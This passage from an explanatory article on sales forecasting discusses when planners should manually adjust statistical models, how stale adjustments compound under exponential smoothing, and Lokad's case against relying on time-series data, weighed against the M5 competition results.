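Early in the pandemic, planners' judgment replaced statistical forecasts for many products. Fildes and colleagues consider this inevitable, but they warn against abandoning models too soon, since parts of the old pattern may survive. For example, a planner might estimate the new level of sales while the model still provides the seasonal pattern. Fildes and colleagues cite a case study at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which combining a statistical model with executives' judgment was successful.

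They also dispute claims by software providers that their products make manual adjustment unnecessary. They point out that no automatic system was ready for an event like the pandemic. One of the three, Stephan Kolassa, works for SAP, which sells planning software.

A planner can also allow for an event that is likely but not certain. If the shop has a 70% chance of winning a contract for 30 units a week, the planner can add 0.7 × 30 = 21 units to the average forecast. The contract will actually add either 0 or 30 units a week, so the shop should also plan its stock for both outcomes.

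A correct manual adjustment can become a mistake if nobody removes it as the model adapts. Suppose the shop wins the contract, the planner adds 30 units to each weekly forecast, and the model uses exponential smoothing with an α of 0.2. After five weeks of higher sales, the model's own forecast has risen by about 20 units. If the planner still adds 30, the total is about 20 units too high.

Companies can check whether adjustments help by recording the forecast before and after each one and comparing both with a simple benchmark. The models also need to be compared with a simple benchmark, because *Know your time series* cites an estimate that companies' existing forecasting tools do no better than simple methods for almost half of all series.

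### The case for abandoning time series

Lokad, a company that sells supply-chain software, argues that businesses should stop basing their planning on time series, whether or not they use ARIMA models. A series of weekly sales omits who bought the product, what else they bought, and what they would have chosen if it had been out of stock.

Those omissions can matter when customers change. If weekly sales stay at 100 while a shop loses 20 regular buyers and gains 20 people trying the product for the first time, the weekly totals do not show the change. The Kiwi Bubbles study supports Lokad on this point, because records of individual purchases revealed a slowdown that a model with constant buying rates missed.

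Lokad makes a similar argument about suppliers. A large order can use up a factory's capacity and delay the orders that follow, so treating each product's delivery time as a separate series misses this connection. Companies also have to fill containers and buy in fixed packs. Fildes and colleagues agree that forecast accuracy sometimes hardly matters. If a shop expects demand of 0.2 units before the next delivery and the product comes in boxes of 24, it will order one box or none, whether the average forecast error is 150% or 350%.

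Models built on richer data can also lose accuracy when the process changes. A model of how customers switch between products learns those habits from past purchases, and a new competitor can alter them. Such a model also has more parameters than a model of a single series, so it may need more data after a break.

Lokad sells the alternative that it recommends, and its article gives no accuracy figures. Lokad also concedes that time-series analysis is "not wrong" but insufficient. The leading entries in M5 combined sales histories with prices and events, which supports adding information to the sales history rather than abandoning it. But according to Fildes and colleagues, the winning entry was more accurate than exponential smoothing for only 58.5% of product-store combinations.
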